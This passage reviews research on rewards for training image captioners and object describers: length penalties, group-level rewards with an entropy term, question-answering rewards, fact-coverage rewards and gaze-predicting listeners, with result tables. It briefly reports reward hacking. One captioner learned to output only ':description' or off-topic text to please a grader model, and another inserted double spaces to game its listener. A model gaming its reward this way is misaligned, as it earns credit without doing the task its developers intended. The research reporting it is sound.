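Wright and Suhr rewarded a vision-language model when a model listener pointed to the right object, which made its long descriptions even longer. In a further test, they applied a stricter length penalty, subtracting 0.05 per token from the reward, which ranged from −1 to 1. A separate listener model, Qwen2.5-VL, then tried to find the objects.

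| Training | Words per description | Objects the listener model found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 45.7% |
| Reward for the right choice | 19.7 | 61.9% |
| The same reward with a price on length | 9.5 | 61.1% |

The penalty on words cut the number of words by half but lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so most of the removed words had evidently done little to help this listener.

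A uniform penalty on words also removes some that help people. People almost always find the right pin after "the small pin", so adding "blue" can do little for their accuracy, though it may help them find the pin sooner. If "blue" only adds speed, even the smallest penalty discourages it, just as it discourages padding. A captioner might still keep "blue" if its listener model assigned some probability to other pins after "the small pin", but this would happen by chance. Keeping useful redundancy deliberately requires a reward that includes the reader's effort.

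### Identifying the right group instead of the right picture

A short description can still include the wrong details. Nie and colleagues give the example of a newspaper caption that identifies a player and also mentions the player's ethnicity. In an article about a sports event, the caption could suggest that the newspaper thinks ethnicity is relevant to the game, but it might be entirely appropriate in an article about diversity in athletics. Which details belong depends on the issue, meaning the question the reader wants settled.

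Nie and colleagues represent an issue by sorting the pictures into groups according to their answer. For the sports article, each group might contain the players in one position. A caption then scores well if it tells the listener which group the target belongs to, even if the listener can't tell which member of the group it is. If $g(t)$ is the target's group, the score is

$$G(u,t) = \ln \sum_{o \in g(t)} P_L(o \mid u)$$

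When every picture has a group to itself, this is the ordinary discriminative reward.

The group score gives a captioner no reason to leave out surplus details, so Nie and colleagues added the entropy of the listener's beliefs about the group:

$$H(u,t) = -\sum_{o \in g(t)} P_L(o \mid u)\, \ln P_L(o \mid u)$$

The entropy is zero if the description singles out one picture, and higher if the listener assigns similar probabilities to several pictures in the group. The combined score is $(1-\beta)G + \beta H$, where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the entropy.

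Suppose the target is a small red square, and the distractors are a large red square, a small blue square and a large blue circle. The reader only wants to know the colour and shape, so the two red squares form one group and each of the other two figures is its own group. The scores below assume yes-or-no word meanings and equal weights ($\beta = 0.5$).

| Description | Log probability of the target | Log probability of the right group | Entropy | Combined score |
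|---|---|---|---|---|
| "square" | −1.10 | −0.41 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| "red square" | −0.69 | **0** | 0.69 | **0.35** |
| "small red square" | **0** | **0** | 0 | 0 |

A discriminative reward gives the highest score to "small red square", the longest description. The group score is the same for "red square" and "small red square", since both settle the issue. Adding the entropy gives "red square" the higher score, because that description leaves the listener undecided between two squares that differ only in size.

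A small penalty per word would also break the tie. At 0.1 per word, the group scores become −0.51 for "square", −0.20 for "red square" and −0.30 for "small red square". "Red square" scores highest at any penalty below about 0.41. With the ordinary discriminative reward, the same kind of penalty can shorten the description, but it never selects "red square", the one that answers the reader's question. "Small red square" scores highest below 0.55 per word, and "square" scores highest above that.

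The entropy term is also meant to discourage captions that mention features belonging only to other members of the target's group, which Nie and colleagues noticed in their captioner's output. Here, "large red square" gets a perfect group score of 0 even though the target is small, because the phrase still leads the listener to the right group. Either the entropy term or a word cost would rank it below "red square", but not below the true description "small red square". To favor the true description over the false one, the method relies on the captioner itself to give false descriptions a low probability.

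Entropy doesn't discourage every kind of surplus detail. If both red squares had a black outline, "red square with a black outline" would get the same combined score as "red square", whereas a word penalty would lower the longer description's score. Too much weight on entropy also favours vagueness, and "square" would score highest if $\beta$ were above about 0.91.

The scores also depend on which other pictures are in the set. "A red shape" would score as well as "a red square", because everything red in this set is a square. A reader who couldn't see the set would not learn the shape from "a red shape". Adding a red circle to the distractors would solve this problem.

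### The bird experiments

Nie and colleagues tested these scores on photographs of birds. They applied the scores while the captioner chose each word, as in the experiments with adjustable pressure. Their collection has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled for features such as wing colour and bill shape. The team used 17 of these features as issues. The wing colour issue, for example, put all the birds with brown wings in one group.

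A program searched each caption for key words to determine which features it mentioned. Recall measures how often captions address the issue, and precision falls when they also address other issues. In a separate test, 105 people read captions without seeing the photographs. For each caption, they had to answer a question about the bird or report that the caption didn't contain the answer.

| Source of captions | Recall | Precision | Captions in which people found an answer |
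|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioner | 21.1% | 10.5% | 20.9% |
| Pressure to identify the photograph | 21.7% | 11.2% | 24.5% |
| Pressure to identify the group | 42.5% | 18.7% | 42.1% |
| The same with the entropy term | 46.6% | 16.6% | 44.0% |
| People | – | – | 33.3% |

Pressure to identify the exact photograph only slightly increased how often people found an answer, and the increase could be due to chance. Pressure to identify the group about doubled the rate. The resulting captions also did better than the human captions, but the people who wrote those didn't know which questions would be asked.

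The entropy term was mainly meant to reduce irrelevant detail, but in this test precision fell from 18.7% to 16.6% when it was added. Nie and colleagues call the version with the entropy term "definitively the best", which is true of its recall but not of the measure that combines recall and precision (24.5, compared with 25.9 without the term). One possible reason for the drop in precision is the problem with the black outlines. Birds with the same wing colour may share many other features, and mentioning those hardly lowers the entropy.

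The effect also varied greatly between features. On a measure of how well captions covered each feature, the entropy term raised the score for back colour from 32.6 to 66.7 but lowered the score for leg colour from 45.6 to 7.4.

Every version had low precision, so the captions still contained a lot of detail unrelated to the issue. The test with people recorded whether they could find an answer, but not how long they took or what they thought of the rest of the caption, so it doesn't show whether the extra detail bothered them.

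### Captions that answer questions

A developer who can't specify one issue could instead reward captions that settle many. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained a captioner this way:

1. A large vision-language model writes multiple-choice questions about a picture.
2. A smaller model tries each question with and without the picture. The program keeps the question only if this model gets it right with the picture and wrong without it.
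3. The captioner describes the picture without knowing the questions.
4. A language model that can't see the picture answers the questions from the caption, several times over and with the options in a different order each time. The reward is the proportion of correct answers.

If the caption mentions a "red frisbee", for example, the language model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour.

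The captioner had 3 billion parameters. Another language model, using only its captions, answered an average of 39.9% of questions correctly across eleven tests before the captioner was trained and 48.3% afterward, the same as with captions from a 72-billion-parameter model. The improvement was largest for infographics, from 40.2% to 64.8%. These tests work in much the same way as the reward, so they show that the captions contain more of the answers, but not that people would find them easier to use.

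The question reward avoided a problem that Xing and colleagues found when they tried two models as direct graders of captions. One gave higher scores to short captions, and training with it eventually produced captions that consisted only of ":description". The other gave higher scores to long ones, and the captioner learned to write long passages unrelated to the picture. The question reward avoids this length bias because it depends on whether multiple-choice answers are correct.

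But this reward can encourage overinformative captions, because the captioner has to prepare for every question that might come up. Suppose a detail answers one question in 20, and each question has four options. Without the detail, the language model has to guess on that question and is right a quarter of the time. Mentioning it therefore raises the average reward by 0.75/20, or about 0.04. The original version didn't penalize length, so including the detail would increase the reward even though 19 questions out of 20 don't need it.

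Using more questions per picture made little difference. One question per picture raised the average score on five tests from 40.6% to 48.0%, and three raised it to 48.5%. This suggests that the captioner mainly learns what questions about pictures usually concern, which is useful but different from knowing what a particular reader wants.

### Facts that no question covers

In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a question-based reward measures only what its questions cover. Models tend to write questions about conspicuous things, so the reward does less to encourage captions that mention rare or fine details, or how objects relate to each other. A false statement also isn't penalized if none of the questions concern it.

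Yang and colleagues' results only partly support this second objection. On an image test that scores accuracy and coverage separately, training with the question reward raised accuracy from 79.3 to 80.5 and coverage from 59.3 to 73.7. Video captions, however, became less precise. In one test of object descriptions, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8%, but precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in precision partly to mistakes in the longer captions and partly to true details that the reference captions didn't mention.

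Lu and colleagues propose a different reward, in which a model compares each new caption with a reference caption and uses the picture to settle any disagreement. The model then scores the caption out of ten for correctness, completeness and writing quality, which includes conciseness. The program multiplies these scores by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, so one point for completeness counts as much as four points for writing quality. The stated ideal is an error-free caption that covers every fact in the picture.

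The resulting captions average 1,511 words, compared with 351 to 497 for four leading models. Human annotators checked captions of 500 images for missing and false facts. Lu and colleagues' captions had about 8.3 confirmed omissions and 1.0 errors per image, while captions from Seed 2.0 Pro, a much more concise model, had 8.6 omissions and 0.9 errors. With about 1,000 more words per image, Lu and colleagues' captions left out only about one fewer fact for every three images. Even this difference may be inflated, because the annotators looked for facts that appeared in the other models' captions, which made them more likely to find omissions in short captions.

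Lu and colleagues reasonably criticize question-based rewards, but their own reward represents a reader's needs less well. It penalizes every omission, whereas a cooperative speaker leaves out most of what is true. Such captions could be valuable as training data for other models, which is one of the uses the team intends. The annotators checked whether the facts were right but not whether anyone would want to read the captions.

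### A listener that responds to each word

Wright and Suhr's main experiment accounts for the listener's effort. They trained a listener model on 16,982 eye-movement recordings of people listening to descriptions of objects in photographs. The model predicts where a person will look after hearing each word. On recordings not used in training, its predicted gaze ended on the right object 84.4% of the time.

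One of their rewards gives each word credit for bringing the gaze closer to the target. If $d_k$ is the distance between the gaze and the target after word $k$, and $d_0$ is the distance at the start, the reward for that word is

$$r_k = \frac{d_{k-1} - d_k}{d_0}$$

Suppose the listener's gaze starts 200 pixels from the man in the pink shirt. If "man" brings it to within 120 pixels and "pink" then brings it to him, "man" gets a reward of 0.4 and "pink" gets 0.6. Adding "gray pants" after that gets no reward, and a detail that makes the listener look elsewhere gets a negative one. The rewards can't add up to more than 1, however many words the description has.

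Another reward credits every word if the gaze reaches the target at any time. A third credits only the words up to the moment the gaze reaches the target, and also credits ending the description.

About 600 people then listened to a computer voice read the descriptions and clicked on the objects they thought it was describing. Times are measured from the start of the speech.

| Source of descriptions | People found the object | Words | Seconds to find it |
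|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.2% | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Reward for the final choice only | 86.0% | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Reward if the gaze ever reaches the target | 80.0% | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Reward for progress with each word | 75.5% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Reward for words until the gaze first reaches the target | 73.3% | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| People | 92.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The 4.0 words and 80.0% accuracy that the abstract presents together come from different models. The model that learned from progress with each word was about as successful as the starting model, and its descriptions helped people find the objects three seconds sooner. Most of the starting model's extra words therefore took up listeners' time without making them more accurate overall.

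The reward for the final choice raised accuracy much more, and people took only 0.6 seconds longer than with the starting model. A description that slows people down may well be better when a wrong choice has serious consequences.

The times probably overstate the delay, because people had little reason to click early when the experiment didn't move on until the voice had finished. They still clicked early for 41% of the descriptions from the model trained on final choices, compared with 5% of the human descriptions. This suggests they had often heard enough well before the end.

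The trained models also failed to adjust their descriptions to the distractors. People used an average of 1.4 words when the photograph contained no similar objects and 5.0 when it contained others of the same type. The model rewarded for progress used 3.9 and 3.6 words, respectively, so its descriptions were longer than people's when a word or two was enough and shorter when listeners needed more detail. Listeners found only 64.3% of its targets among similar objects. The other three trained models in the table also used slightly fewer words for the harder photographs.

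### How much the gaze adds

The shorter descriptions seem to come mainly from rewarding individual words, not from predicting gaze. Wright and Suhr also used an ordinary listener model that pointed to a place in the photograph after each word. With the reward for progress, this model produced descriptions of 4.4 words, and people found 73.9% of the objects, nearly the same as with the gaze model. When the gaze-trained listener predicted only the final point, descriptions were 21.5 words long.

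The gaze model did make the descriptions more natural. The speaker relied mostly on position, as people do, when it was rewarded for progress. With the ordinary listener, it learned to insert double spaces in 53% of its descriptions. Wright and Suhr suspect that these extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target without adding meaning.

Gaze is also an imperfect sign of understanding, because a listener may look at the right object by accident. One model was trained with a reward based on the number of words before the predicted gaze first reached the target, and the gaze stayed there afterwards only 37% of the time. With Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, this model balanced length and accuracy better than the others in the main comparison, but people found slightly fewer objects with its descriptions than with the starting model's.

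Training a model to copy human descriptions may work better than any of these rewards. Wright and Suhr trained the same starting model on about 88 human descriptions, 1% of a set of 8,800. Qwen2.5-VL then found 60.3% of the objects from the model's descriptions, which averaged 3.3 words. When the model was trained with the reward for progress instead, Qwen2.5-VL found 51.4% from descriptions that averaged 4.9 words. Adding that reward after training on the human examples lowered accuracy to 55.2%. Two of the four test sets came from the same collection as the human examples, which probably helped the model trained only on those examples. No people tested that model's descriptions.

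The results also depended heavily on the starting model. Wright and Suhr repeated the training with two other models and kept the settings they had chosen for the first, called Molmo. With Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, the reward for the final choice had these effects:

| Starting model | Words, before → after | Objects found, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 16.4 → 19.7 | 45.7% → 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.2 → 12.1 | 28.3% → 53.0% |
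| PaliGemma | 3.1 → 1.6 | 31.8% → 42.9% |

This comparison confirms that the starting model matters, but not in the way the earlier training experiments suggested. The longest descriptions grew and the shortest ones shrank, so starting length alone can't predict the direction of the change.

The gaze rewards didn't transfer well either. The reward for progress lowered LLaVA-1.5's success from 28.3% to 20.5%. Wright and Suhr attribute the uneven results to differences between the models and to not adjusting the settings for each one.

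### When the reader's purpose is unknown

All of these designs depend on a choice about what the listener needs. The researchers who use gaze assume that the listener wants to find an object. With question-based rewards, the questions that a model writes determine what matters. Nie and colleagues' method can represent many purposes, but someone has to choose the groups.

For the bird pictures, the labels supplied the groups. For everyday photographs, Nie and colleagues used questions that people had written for an existing dataset. They took all the photographs that shared a question and grouped them by answer. A model that answers questions about pictures could sort photographs that have no human answers. Captions still included some irrelevant details even when the model was given the issue. For example, one caption mentioned a tub when the question was about toilets.

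Readers who have already asked a question may prefer a direct answer over a caption. It is harder to know what readers need when they haven't asked anything, but the surrounding page can provide clues. Mohanbabu and Pavel used this context in a browser extension that they tested with blind and low-vision people. Publishers could also state the purpose of each picture, although readers might have a different one.

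Saying more can be cooperative when the purpose of a description is uncertain. Suppose a reader of the coloured-squares description probably wants only the colour and shape, but has a probability $q$ of needing to identify the exact square. Adding "small" to "red square" then raises the expected log probability of meeting the reader's need by $0.69q$. If the penalty for the extra word is 0.1, the word is worth adding when $q$ is above about 0.14. If there is no penalty, it is worth adding whenever $q$ is above zero.

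A detail can be unnecessary for most readers and still be sensible to include. A penalty on length matters more when a captioner serves many kinds of reader, because almost any detail will interest somebody. The size of the penalty should depend on what happens if the detail is missing. A sighted reader can usually look at the picture again, but a blind reader may not know there was anything else to ask about.

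Researchers could combine these designs by collecting questions from actual readers in different settings, such as shopping or reading the news, and telling the captioner which setting it is writing for. The question reward could then favour the details that readers ask about in that setting. Training would still need a penalty on length, since readers in each setting could ask many different questions.

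### What people still need to test

The designs differ in how much researchers have tested them on people.

| Design | What people have tested | What remains to be tested |
|---|---|---|
| Price on length | Nothing yet | Whether people are slower or less accurate at different prices, and whether useful colour words disappear along with the padding |
| Identifying the right group | Whether bird captions contain an answer | Whether people get the right answer, how long they take, and whether the remaining details mislead or annoy them |
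| Answering questions | Nothing yet | Whether people can answer questions of their own, and whether they would choose these captions over shorter ones |
| Covering every fact | Whether facts are missing or false | Whether the additional facts are worth the reading time |
| Estimated gaze | Accuracy and time when looking for objects in visible photographs | Whether the descriptions help people who can't see the photograph or want something other than to find an object |

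Wright and Suhr compared a length penalty with the gaze reward for progress, but only using a model listener. The listener found 61.1% of the objects with the length penalty and 51.4% with the gaze reward, though the length penalty's descriptions were about twice as long (9.5 words versus 4.9). Comparing the two directly with people would be especially useful because it could show whether the extra words are worth the time they take to hear.
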